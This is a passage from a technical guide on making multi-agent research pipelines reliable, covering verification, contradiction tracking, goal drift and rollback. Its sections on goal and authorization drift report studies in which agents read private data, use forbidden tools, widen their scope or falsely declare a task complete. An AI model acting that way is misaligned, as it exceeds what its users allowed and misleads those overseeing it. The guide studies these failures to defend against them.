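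*A second source* helps only if it doesn't depend on the first. Three websites that repeat the magazine's $5 million add no evidence for it. Nechepurenko makes the same point about seven matching hashes, which prove nothing about the system if someone copied one value into seven files. Searching can also create false agreement. If the researcher looks for "Norvane factory closure $5 million", the search engine will rank pages that contain that number higher. Beránek (2026), in *Constraining the Commit Boundary*, calls this "apparent verification" and proposes not counting sources as independent if their records show a shared query, origin or derivation. The rule can't catch a dependency that nobody recorded, and Beránek has not yet built or tested the design. A simple precaution is to leave the suspected answer out of the search.

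A model judge can assess whether a claim is plausible, but it will miss plausible errors. Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's output to five models without the filings. The models' detection rates ranged from 51.4 per cent for Llama 3 70B to 87.0 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B. All five found wrong percentages more easily than wrong dollar amounts, because a large change to a percentage often looks absurd, while a company's costs can be overstated by 20 per cent and still look plausible.

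Adding a second judge helps less than you would expect from each judge's individual miss rate. Qwen missed 45 of the 346 errors and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84. If their mistakes were independent, they would have missed about 11 of the same errors, but they shared 25. Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash shared 30, when 12 would be expected. These models came from different companies, so using another supplier doesn't stop judges from missing the same errors. Newer models may detect more, but even a better model can't tell from the text alone that a believable figure differs from the filing. A judge is more useful when it has a passage to check the claim against, as in Sauron.

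*Passing the claim on as unverified* is often the honest choice. Beránek distinguishes evidence that an agent may use for thinking from evidence that may justify a lasting change. A proposed change is judged a "breach" if accepted evidence contradicts it, "unknown" if support is missing or a conflict remains open, and a "pass" only if every necessary statement has positive support. If several verdicts apply, breach takes priority over unknown, and unknown over pass. An unverified item can raise enough doubt to delay a change, but it can't justify one.

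For Norvane, the researcher may use the $5 million figure as a reason to look for a company statement, and the report may cite it as a former manager's estimate. It must not be counted in the 2025 total as an ordinary cost. Any figure the analyst computes from it must also stay marked as unverified, because a correct calculation does not verify its inputs.

### Spending a limited budget

A long report can contain hundreds of claims, and some checks need a person. The builder can rank the possible checks by their expected benefit per dollar:

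p × d × L / c

p is the probability that the claim is wrong, d is the probability that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of the check, including the expected cost of false alarms. The values in this example are invented.

| Claim | Check | p | d | L | c | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating costs of $48 million | Code opens the cited line | 0.05 | 0.95 | $2,000 | $0.05 | 1,900 |
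| Logistics costs of $6 million | An agent makes a second estimate from shipments | 0.5 | 0.5 | $1,000 | $5 | 50 |
| Closure cost of $5 million | An editor calls the company | 0.4 | 0.7 | $1,000 | $70 | 4 |
| Year in which Norvane was founded | An agent looks for a second source | 0.02 | 0.8 | $20 | $0.50 | 0.64 |

The pipeline checks the operating costs first. They are probably right, but checking them costs almost nothing and other figures depend on them. A $10 budget also covers the second estimate of logistics costs. The phone call is worthwhile but exceeds the budget, so the closure cost stays hedged. The last check isn't worth running even with an unlimited budget, because it would probably cost more than it saves.

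The loss L grows with the number of stages that will use the claim. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) modelled how a single false claim spreads through groups of agents. Using their main formula, they estimated a probability of 0.37 to 0.92, across four communication patterns, that one agent's output leads an agent reading it to adopt the claim. The estimated rate at which agents dropped the claim again never exceeded 0.025 per round. The agents rarely corrected the error without help, and it spread quickly where many of them depended on a central agent. A claim going to a central agent therefore deserves an earlier check than one that only a single stage will read.

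The pipeline can estimate p for each type of claim from the gate's log, as the share of past claims of that type that turned out to be wrong. It should also check a small random sample of the claims it would normally skip. Otherwise it would never again check a type of claim that once seemed reliable, and the estimate for that type would stay low even if a new model had started getting those claims wrong.

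Rewording a claim can use less of the budget than checking it. "A former manager puts the closure cost at up to $5 million" does less damage than "the closure cost $5 million" if the number turns out to be wrong, so the hedge lowers L without a check. This doesn't work for a claim that triggers an action, because a hedge can't be attached to a payment. Checks on such claims shouldn't have to compete with other checks for the budget. If the money runs out before they pass, the action should wait.

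## Handling contradictions and drift in long runs

A gate checks a claim at a handoff, but a run can continue for days afterwards. In that time the claim may stop being true, or another agent may store a claim that contradicts it. The agents can also drift from their goal or exceed their permissions even if every claim they handle is correct.

### How contradictions build up

Some contradictions arise because the world changes after an agent has read about it. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes how a model receives a snapshot and treats it as true, but the resulting action happens later, after prices or stock levels have changed. If Norvane corrects its annual report on the second day of a run, the old cost figure stays in memory, and a search for "operating costs" will still return it.

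Parallel work produces more contradictions. Two researchers, one reading filings and the other reading the press, can each check the memory, find no entry for operating costs and add their own figures. Summaries can then hide the conflict. If a conversation contains "$48 million" and, much later, "corrected to $46 million", a model summarizing it may turn the correction into a range that no source has given, such as "operating costs of $46–48 million".

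### Finding claims that conflict

If each record stores its subject, attribute and period separately from the value, code can find direct conflicts with a lookup. A search for "Norvane, operating costs, 2025" then returns both the $48 million from the annual report and the $53 million from the trade magazine. A match is only a possible conflict, because the two figures may cover different costs. If they do, the attribute needs a more precise name.

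A lookup misses the conflict between "Norvane closed a factory in March" and "All of Norvane's factories ran throughout 2025", because the two claims have different attributes. For such pairs, a builder can use a model trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. But n claims form

n(n − 1)/2

pairs, so 100 claims need 4,950 comparisons and 1,000 claims need 499,500. At a tenth of a second each, the larger set takes almost 14 hours. If the model wrongly flags 1 per cent of the pairs, someone also has to deal with about 5,000 false alarms.

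Comparing each new claim with only a few likely candidates takes much less computation. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks stored memories by similar meaning, shared words and matching attributes. A model then reads at most six of them and labels how each relates to the new evidence, for example as a duplicate, an update, a contradiction or unrelated. 1,000 new claims therefore need at most 6,000 comparisons. The ranking could leave out a relevant memory, and the tests of PACMI can't show how often this happens because each test case contained only six memories.

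*TRACE* (2026) describes a scanner that flags a broad set of possible conflicts and a verifier that checks each pair against the original observations and their order in time. For example, a later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary, but a new destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old one.

Comparing claims two at a time misses conflicts that only appear when three are combined. For example, a report might give operating costs of $48 million, 400,000 appliances and a cost of $150 per appliance. Any two of these figures are compatible, but all three can't be true, because $48 million divided by 400,000 is $120. Code has to repeat the calculation to detect the conflict.

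### A wrong conclusion that nothing contradicts

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*. An assistant checks a software library and records that it passed. The library uses a model signed with a security key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions in passing that the key's owner has revoked it. Six sessions after that, the user asks the assistant to publish the library.

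The stored verdict was true when the assistant wrote it, and the notice mentions only the key. The two statements share no subject, so neither a lookup nor a comparison of sentences finds a conflict. Even when the subjects matched, contradiction alone was an unreliable signal. Graphiti, a memory system that retires a fact when a newer one contradicts it, retired only 90 of 184 stored facts that recorded a pass for an object that had since failed.

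### Storing the reasons with the conclusion

*Truth maintenance* deals with this by storing the reasons for each conclusion, so that a program withdraws a conclusion when a reason for it no longer holds. Doyle's *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977) describes how a program can use these records to update its beliefs when someone retracts a hypothesis. De Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) starts from an architecture in which a problem solver draws inferences and a truth maintenance system records them. In an agent pipeline, the models are the problem solver, and ordinary code keeps the records.

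A *justification* is a set of claims that together support a conclusion. A conclusion stands if every claim in at least one of its justifications stands. A claim taken directly from a source stands as long as the source supports it and nothing has superseded it. Every chain of justifications has to end in a source. Otherwise the analyst could cite the draft for a figure that the writer had taken from the analyst, and each claim would be supported only by the other.

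Here are five records from the Norvane run:

| Record | Claim | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| N-003 | Operating costs were $48 million in 2025 | Annual report for 2025 |
| N-004 | Operating costs were $45 million in 2024 | Annual report for 2024 |
| N-005 | Sales rose 5 per cent in 2025 | Annual report for 2025 |
| N-011 | Operating costs rose 6.7 per cent in 2025 | N-003 and N-004 |
| N-024 | "Costs grew faster than sales." | N-005 and N-011 |

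Norvane then corrects its 2025 operating costs to $46 million and leaves its sales figure unchanged.

1. Code stores the new figure as N-031 and marks N-003 as superseded by it.
2. The growth rate, N-011, has no justification without N-003, so code sets it back to "unverified".
3. The sentence in the report, N-024, rests on N-011 and loses its status too. N-004 and N-005 keep theirs.
4. Code computes the new growth rate, 2.2 per cent, and stores it as N-032.
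5. The writer receives N-005 and N-032 and has to reverse the sentence, because costs now grew more slowly than sales.

A pipeline that only replaced 48 with 46 would print a correct figure next to a false sentence. Code marks the dependent claims "unverified" rather than "contradicted" because a conclusion that loses a supporting reason isn't necessarily false. For example, if the corrected figure had been $47.9 million, the original sentence would still have been true.

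A conclusion can also have a second, independent justification. If Norvane's directors had written that costs outpaced sales, N-024 could have kept its status until someone checked that statement as well. The memory system in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) checks for alternative support, but errors in judging dependencies can still cause missed or needless revisions.

De Kleer's version records the sets of assumptions under which each conclusion holds, so rival assumptions can coexist. Before the correction, nobody had settled whether operating costs were $48 million or $53 million. Costs grew by 6.7 per cent on the first figure and 17.8 per cent on the second, but "costs grew faster than sales" held on both, so the writer could have used that claim without waiting for the correction. However, the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten open conflicts with two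 values each give 1,024, so it makes sense to combine only the conflicts that affect the conclusion in question.

Doyle also describes dependency-directed backtracking, a method that uses the records to trace a belief back to the assumptions underneath it. If Norvane's cost categories add up to $3 million more than the total, code can list every input to the sum and show that only the assumed 12 per cent for logistics has no source.

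Following links is also fast, since a program visits each link only once. The verifier in *Grounded Continuation* (2026), which runs in linear time, finds everything recorded as depending on a withdrawn premise and checks whether a proposed next statement in a conversation relies on any of it.

### How well this works in agent memory

Tether, a system built by Wang, Wu and colleagues, stores each passing verdict with the exact versions of the objects it depends on. When the agent reads its memory, code follows these links through the whole store. If anything a verdict depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees the verdict as unsettled and can check it again.

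The test used 720 simulated requests to publish software, research or manufactured parts, with gpt-6-luna as the agent. The middle column shows how often the agent published an object after something further up that object's chain had failed.

| Memory | Affected objects published | Checks per request |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0.0% | 4.05 |
| Separate facts without links | 61.9% | 1.08 |
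| Mem0 | 42.2% | 2.01 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 3.45 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 3.35 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 2.54 |

Without the links, the agent published 25 per cent of the affected objects even when its prompt contained the entire store of separate facts. Discarding every old verdict after any failure was as safe as Tether but took 32 per cent more checks.

The result depends on complete links. When the user explained the relations two verification sessions after the verdict, Tether recorded only 66 per cent of the links, and the agent published 22.1 per cent of the affected objects. When a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote the memory and acted on it, the publication rate was 30 per cent. In another test, Wang, Wu and colleagues deleted 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the links at random, and the rate rose to 5.8, 10.5 and 21.2 per cent respectively. False links only caused extra checks. This supports using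 the "derived from" field to list every record a model received. The researchers still advise checking everything where links may be missing and a single wrong publication is unacceptable.

The evidence from Wang, Liu and colleagues is weaker. PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative, but the researchers had given it the correct links between memories. Without the step that passes a change on to dependent memories, it made 11 errors, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had six memories and the prompt had room for five entries, so the prompt usually included the new evidence anyway. Links matter more when the failure and the conclusion are far apart, as in the tests of Tether.

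### Superseding a claim without overwriting it

One of the systems compared with PACMI rewrote outdated memories in place. It answered every question about the present correctly, but only 42 per cent of the questions about the past, because the rewriting had erased the old values.

Norvane's memory should therefore be append-only. A correction adds a record that identifies the one it replaces, and the old text is kept unless the law requires its deletion. An editor can then see why Tuesday's draft gave $48 million. If the correction turns out to be wrong, code can add another record that restores the old figure, and the links show which conclusions to revisit.

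It is also better to compute a claim's current status each time it is read than to store that status as a new fact. When Wang, Wu and colleagues saved Tether's withdrawals permanently, the share of affected objects published rose from 0.3 to 2.0 per cent, because the model maintaining the memory later read these computed values as if someone had stated them.

The old records clutter searches. For questions about the present, 34 per cent of the entries PACMI retrieved were outdated or depended on something outdated, compared with 20 per cent for a version that didn't protect historical records. Norvane can use code to leave superseded records out of a prompt unless the task concerns the past.

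### Drifting away from the goal

*Goal drift* occurs when an agent's behaviour gradually departs from its assigned goal. For example, an agent asked to report on Norvane's annual costs might run forty searches about the factory closure and then write a report on the closure instead.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured drift in a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions told it either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. Emails and news articles then argued for the opposite goal without ordering the agent to change. If φ_b is the share of the budget invested according to the goal in an undisturbed run, and φ_e is the share in the test run, then

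drift = φ_b − φ_e

A negative result counts as 0. An agent that invests 80 per cent in line with its goal when undisturbed and 60 per cent under pressure has a drift of 0.2.

With an explicit profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 over 30 steps. In a second test, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal before returning to the main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps on the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely kept to the main goal even after 64. Agents more often failed to sell old holdings than bought new ones that didn't fit the goal. A writer whose brief has changed might similarly write suitable new paragraphs but leave the old ones in the report.

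To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. Agents seem to drift more because they imitate the behaviour already in their prompt than because the original instruction is far back. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

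Newer models resist the pressure better than these old ones. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the profit test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then let these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. A pipeline creates the same situation when a cheap model works first and hands its whole conversation to a stronger one. The study used ten runs per setting. A smaller test in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect varies a lot between environments.

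### Drifting beyond the permissions

An agent can keep its goal and still do more than it may. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who asks for a follow-up email. The contact record in the prompt is sufficient, but the agent also reads private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. No attacker or instruction pushes it to do so. They distinguish four kinds of *authorization drift*:

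| Kind | What the agent does | Possible case in the Norvane run |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Reads information outside its permission | The researcher searches the editor's mailbox for the former manager's address |
| Tool | Uses a tool it may not use | The writer publishes the draft |
| Scope | Does more than the task asks | The analyst also rates Norvane's shares |
| Time | Continues beyond the intended period | The researcher sets up a weekly search after the report is finished |

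The benchmark has 648 tasks in seven domains, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that is not permitted. Code counts a breach when a tool call matches one on a list of forbidden calls. A model judges whether the agent completed the task, without seeing the forbidden steps. The table shows six of the 13 models tested.

| Model | Completed | With a breach | Completed without a breach |
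|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed the most tasks also broke the most boundaries. Llama-4-Maverick rarely completed tasks or broke boundaries. Ministral-3-14B had the highest share of clean completions, although some other models finished more tasks.

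The rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because every task includes a temptation to do so. Task selection may also have raised the rates. Cao, Zeng and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut, and half of those runs came from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had the highest rate in the results. A person who audited 20 tasks found the permitted route workable in only 70 per cent of them. But at least one model finished without a breach on 86 per cent of the tasks analysed, so most breaches were probably avoidable.

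Agents tended to collect unauthorized data in the first half of a run and to expand the task's scope or duration in the second half. Cao, Zeng and colleagues therefore suggest limiting early information gathering and checking later whether the task is already complete.

### Drift within a run and differences between runs

An agent drifts when its work gets worse during a run, which a builder can detect by comparing early and late steps. This is a different problem from instability, where the same task succeeds in one run and fails in another. To measure instability, the builder repeats the task and calculates the share of runs that differ from the most common outcome. If seven of ten runs end in an accepted report, the instability is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3.

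In the authorization tests, which ran each task four times, Claude Sonnet 4.6's breaches were concentrated on certain tasks. It had a breach in at least one run on 66 per cent of tasks, compared with the roughly 97 per cent expected if breaches had occurred independently at its average rate. On the tasks with any breach, breaches occurred in about 86 per cent of runs, so simply running such a task again is unlikely to help. Cao, Zeng and colleagues also present it as a sign of persistence that every model's overall breach rate varied by less than 0.02 between runs. This is weaker evidence, because a rate averaged over several hundred tasks would vary by only about 0.02 even if the runs were independent.

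In *Vending-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark by Backlund and Petersson, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. Menon and colleagues cite its finding that models differ greatly in how well they follow a complex goal over a long period. A low average score on such a test could mean that every run slowly declines or that a few runs collapse. The balance at the end of each simulated day would show which happened.

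Behaviour can also shift across many short runs that each pass every check. O'Reilly describes a customer service agent that is allowed to offer discounts of up to 15 per cent and gradually learns to offer the maximum to everyone. O'Reilly proposes a monitor that raises an alarm when an agent's average discount over seven days exceeds 14.5 per cent.

### Bringing an agent back on course

A pipeline can keep the goal in a file that no agent can edit and insert it into the prompt at every stage. The goal's wording also matters, since telling the agent in the fund simulation that profit was its "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in all four models. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), an agent abandoned its own plan at nearly every step when it lacked its store of commitments, but it completed no tasks with or without the store.

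Restating the goal may not be enough when the conversation history favors a different one. After 15 steps of a run, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched to the new one.

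The file also needs versions, because users change their minds. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tested agents on requests that users revised mid-task. Agents often dropped a deleted goal correctly, but in tasks that required function calls, a common error was putting a new value in the wrong field. For Norvane, code should therefore store the company, year and cost categories as named fields and update each one separately.

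Every action needs a permission check. Code can do this by comparing each tool call with the original permission file and blocking whatever the file doesn't allow. The best evidence comes from customer service tests by He and colleagues, in which such a monitor kept all runs within the rules and the agents completed more tasks. However, some boundaries in the authorization tests were unwritten professional norms, which this kind of monitor can't enforce.

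Planning in advance is a poor replacement for this check. When Cao, Zeng and colleagues had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B write a plan before acting, its breach rate fell from 61 to 8 per cent, but the share of runs completed without a breach also fell, from 37 to about 21 per cent. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a check at the end may find a deviation only after the agent has done a lot of work, and proposes training a separate model to supervise the run. Sometimes a simpler comparison of the current state with the goal is enough. In a case from *AndroidReality* (2026), a phone agent told to set the screen to full brightness dismissed a pop-up message and then declared the task complete. With a component that compared the screen with the task, it went back and moved the slider.

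Starting a fresh context removes the history that an agent might imitate. The evidence that this reduces drift is indirect. Drift mostly disappeared when filler replaced the earlier behaviour, and several models drifted when they were given another agent's conversation. Code should assemble the new prompt from the goal file, the permission file, the current claims and the list of failed attempts, because a summary written by the drifting agent could carry the drift into the new context.

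None of this reverses what the agent did while it was off course. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) proposes going back to the last series of steps that fit the goal and listing every change the agent has made to outside systems since then, because deleting the conversation doesn't undo changes such as payments.

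## Returning to an earlier state after a failure

Suppose the researcher in the Norvane pipeline can also buy documents, and the writer can email the company. On the second day, a final check shows that a file labelled "annual report 2025" actually contains the 2024 report, so nearly every figure is a year old. Code can restore the files from the first morning in seconds. But since then the pipeline has bought a market study for $400 and asked Norvane's press office to confirm operating costs of $45 million for the wrong year.

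### What makes a state recoverable

A *checkpoint* is a saved state from which a run can resume. Going back to one repairs the damage only if three conditions hold:

- Code saved the checkpoint after the state had passed its checks. A program that saves after every step also saves its mistakes.
- The run has a complete record of what it has changed in outside systems since then.
- The builder knows a way to undo or offset each of those changes.

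Few agent systems can return to an earlier state after a failure. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works.

*Cordon* (2026) keeps the list of outside changes short by holding emails and payments in a queue, much like the outbox in *Mnemosyne*, while the agent edits local files and data freely. Code releases the queue only if the work fits the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the policy, and the local state can be restored to an earlier point. If the work fails, code discards both the local edits and the queue. Rollback doesn't cover effects that have already left the queue. Delaying an action also doesn't help when the agent needs its result to continue, as when Norvane's researcher has to buy the market study before reading it.

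### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Whether an action needs approval in advance depends mainly on what could be done about it afterwards. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of action that change the outside world:

| Kind | Definition | Norvane example | When it may run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Moving a draft to another folder | At once, if code has recorded the old location |
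| Compensable | No exact undo exists, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Buying a study that the seller takes back for a fee | At once below a set cost, if code has stored what a return requires |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Emailing the press office | After approval |

*Compensation* is a new action that offsets an earlier one. A correction email may limit the harm from the first email, but the press office has still read the first one. Rollback also can't recover the tokens and time the run has used.

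*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions when the policy is written and requires explicit authorization for those that can't be compensated. That authorization can be a general rule. Norvane's policy could authorize all emails to the editor in advance but require a person to approve each email to the company.

Builders can also make actions safer by changing the tools. The cloud repair system STRATUS moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them, so the action can be undone, and it refuses destructive actions that it can't make reversible. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) restricts its repair agents to seven predefined operations, and code validates every plan before any of it runs. If a plan breaks a constraint, the planning agent is told which one and has up to three attempts.

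### How a saga works

A database can treat several changes as one unit, so that either all take effect or none do, and nobody sees them half finished. This is impractical when the changes take hours and involve different companies' systems, because a hotel, for example, won't block its booking system while an agent looks for a train.

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the *saga* in 1987 for such long tasks. It divides the task into smaller transactions T₁ to Tₙ, each complete in itself, and pairs each Tᵢ with a compensation Cᵢ. If every step succeeds, the run is T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. If step j fails, the run is

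T₁, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this to a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. If the Cologne hotel turns out to be full, the saga goes like this:

1. Book the flight to Berlin.
2. Book the Berlin hotel.
3. Book the train to Cologne.
4. Try to book the Cologne hotel, which fails.
5. Cancel the train.
6. Cancel the Berlin hotel.
7. Cancel the flight and pay the airline's fee.

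The compensations run in reverse because later steps can depend on earlier ones. For example, if a saga opens an account and then pays money into it, it has to withdraw the money before closing the account.

The traveller has no bookings but has lost the fee, so the original state isn't fully restored. Other people could also see the effects of the unfinished trip. For example, someone may have found the Berlin hotel full and gone elsewhere. Chang and Geng accept such effects to avoid holding locks for a long time.

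A compensation can itself fail, so the software should retry it a limited number of times and then hand it to a person. The option to compensate can also expire. A hotel booking is compensable until the free cancellation period ends, and after that it may be irreversible. The saga should therefore leave the bookings that are hardest to cancel until last, as far as the order of the task allows. Chang and Geng store confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines outside the model's context, where the software can still find them many steps later.

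### A refund that times out

Sagas require code that can detect whether each step succeeded. Suppose a pipeline refunds a customer $80 and the payment service doesn't answer within 30 seconds. The request may never have arrived, or the confirmation may have been lost after the service issued the refund. If the pipeline simply sends the request again, the customer may receive $160.

An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but sending $80 isn't. An *idempotency key* makes the refund safe to repeat, provided that the payment service supports such keys:

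1. Before the first attempt, code creates the key R-5521-1 for this refund and saves it with the amount and the status "pending".
2. Code sends the request with the key.
3. The service pays $80 and stores the result under the key, but its answer gets lost.
4. After the timeout, code sends the same request with the same key.
5. The service recognises the key and returns the stored result without paying again.
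6. Code changes the status to "completed".

The key has to identify the intended refund, not the attempt. If a model writes a new key for each tool call, the service treats a retry as a separate refund. A key computed only from the customer and the amount would block a legitimate second refund of $80 next month. Services may also delete old keys, so code should check the outcome of an old request before repeating it.

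If the service doesn't support keys, code can search for a refund with that order number before trying again. This is less reliable than using a key, because a slow first request may still go through after the search.

If a refund step times out and a later failure triggers compensation, code has to find out whether the refund happened before deciding whether to reverse it. The reversal needs its own key.

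### Sagas in agent systems

SagaLLM keeps three kinds of records outside the models: the data for the task, a log of every operation with its inputs and outputs, and a graph of which operations depend on which. If a booking in a travel plan fails, the system can use the graph to find what else has to change and replan only that part of the trip.

Chang and Geng tested four models on planning problems in March 2025. In one problem, friends are travelling to a wedding when an accident at 1:00 p.m. triples travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver called Pat leave for the airport at about 1:00, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. An unchangeable log of completed actions would rule out such a plan. It also allows a more precise estimate. If Pat is 10 minutes into a 40-minute drive and all of the rest is affected, the drive takes

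10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes

These tests show that models can lose track of what has already happened. They provide little evidence about compensation, because the problems involved schedules rather than real bookings, and Chang and Geng present case studies without success rates.

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) criticise SagaLLM for relying on a model to write the recovery code, choose the compensations and find their inputs. Their software intercepts and logs each tool call before it runs. When a call fails, it retries temporary errors, then asks a model for an alternative tool, and finally runs the compensations in reverse order. It looks for each compensation in the tool's definition, then in the developer's settings, and asks a model only if neither specifies one.

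The software also adds a summary of the rollback to the agent's context. In one example, an agent changes a customer's flight and hotel, and a second agent charges a change fee. If the hotel change fails, the software restores the old flight and records what happened. The second agent can then see that nothing changed and that it shouldn't charge the fee.

Perera and colleagues report that their method was at least 1.5 to 8 times better than model-based recovery in time and tokens on complex problems. They added unsolvable tasks to one of their two benchmarks because every original task could still succeed after a retry. The added tasks make that benchmark a better test of rollback, but savings in time and tokens don't show how often a run left an unwanted booking behind.

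If the software finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. This default is risky because it would treat an email tool as harmless. Norvane should treat an unknown tool as irreversible until someone has classified it. Timed-out calls also need their own status, because the software marks any call that returns an error as failed, even though the call may have taken effect.

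### Undoing failed repairs in STRATUS

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) most directly measures what undoing adds to retrying. Its agents repair faults in simulated cloud systems. One agent detects the fault, a second diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes repairs that make things worse.

To decide what counts as worse, code computes the severity of a state s:

μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

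The weights w₁ to w₃ are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. Each repair attempt then follows four steps:

1. Save the current state.
2. Run at most 20 commands. Before each change, put the old state of the affected resource on a stack.
3. Compute the severity again.
4. Keep the repair if severity is no higher than before. Otherwise take the entries off the stack one by one, latest first, and restore each resource.

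Severity may rise during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so the system keeps the repair. An upgrade with a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the system undoes the upgrade.

Chen and colleagues prove that severity never exceeds its starting level between attempts. The proof requires that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing restores the old state exactly. They acknowledge that exact undo remains difficult when a change affects other applications or external services. The guarantee doesn't cover severity during an attempt, so people using the cloud service might notice the rise to 18 even though other agents don't see it. The rule also doesn't ensure progress, because it accepts a repair that leaves severity unchanged.

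They tested the design with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems:

| Version | Problems solved | Mean time | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries after undoing | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying helped little when each attempt started from the state left by the previous failure. With undo, the agents solved six more problems at slightly lower cost. If undoing made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 5 per cent of the time, so the benefit is probably real, but 13 problems are too few to estimate its size. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may need fewer attempts.

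On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved 50 per cent of problems (9 of 18) with GPT-4o, while the benchmark's own agent solved 9.2 per cent. This result is less convincing because in eight problems the agents benefited from a quirk of the test, in which restarting a faulty component made the fault disappear. Chen and colleagues warn that a restart may not fix real faults such as a wrong configuration.

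Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulations. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), which reviews research on cloud reliability, found only one study of agent applications in production.

### Repairing a copy and merging it

A pipeline can avoid much of this undoing if the agent never works on the original. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) describes such a design for data pipelines, which turn source tables into new tables for other programs. In the paper's example, a pipeline builds table A from taxi trips and city zones, then builds table B from table A.

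Every run works on a *branch*, a copy that shares the production data until something changes. New tables exist only on the branch. If the run succeeds, the platform *merges* the branch, which replaces production tables A and B in a single step. If the run fails after writing A but before writing B, the platform doesn't merge the branch, and other programs keep reading the old A and B, which still match.

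An agent can use the same mechanism to repair a failed pipeline:

1. The agent reads the error logs and inspects the tables.
2. It creates a branch from the production data.
3. It changes the pipeline's code or software versions and runs it on the branch.
4. A verifier, which is a function written by the data's owner, examines the branch and returns true or false.
5. If the answer is true, the platform merges the branch. Otherwise production stays as it was.

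The owner can also withhold permission to merge, so that a person has to approve every repair. The owner can reverse even a merged change, because old versions remain available.

Tagliabue and Greco demonstrated this on one simulated fault, a pipeline crash caused by two incompatible software packages. In a sample run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the logs, created a branch and changed the software settings. Some models, including GPT-5-mini, failed but did not damage production. The researchers, who work for the company that makes the platform, describe this as a feasibility demonstration rather than a benchmark and report no success rates.

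They also didn't test whether a verifier can catch a bad repair that runs without errors. Suppose an agent fixes the crash by deleting every trip with a missing zone. The pipeline finishes and both tables have the right format, but a tenth of the trips are gone. A verifier that only looks for the tables would approve the merge. To catch the missing trips, it would also have to compare the number of trips and the total fares with the source table.

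The design works well here partly because the pipeline's functions have no internet access, so a discarded branch leaves no outside effects. It suits Norvane's list of figures and its drafts, but discarding a branch can't undo an email sent to the press office. Two branches can also conflict. If someone has changed production since the agent made its copy, the verifier should run again on the combined version before the merge.

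### How recovery can restore the failure

Restoring a checkpoint exactly also erases the information gathered since then, so Norvane's researcher could download the mislabelled file again.

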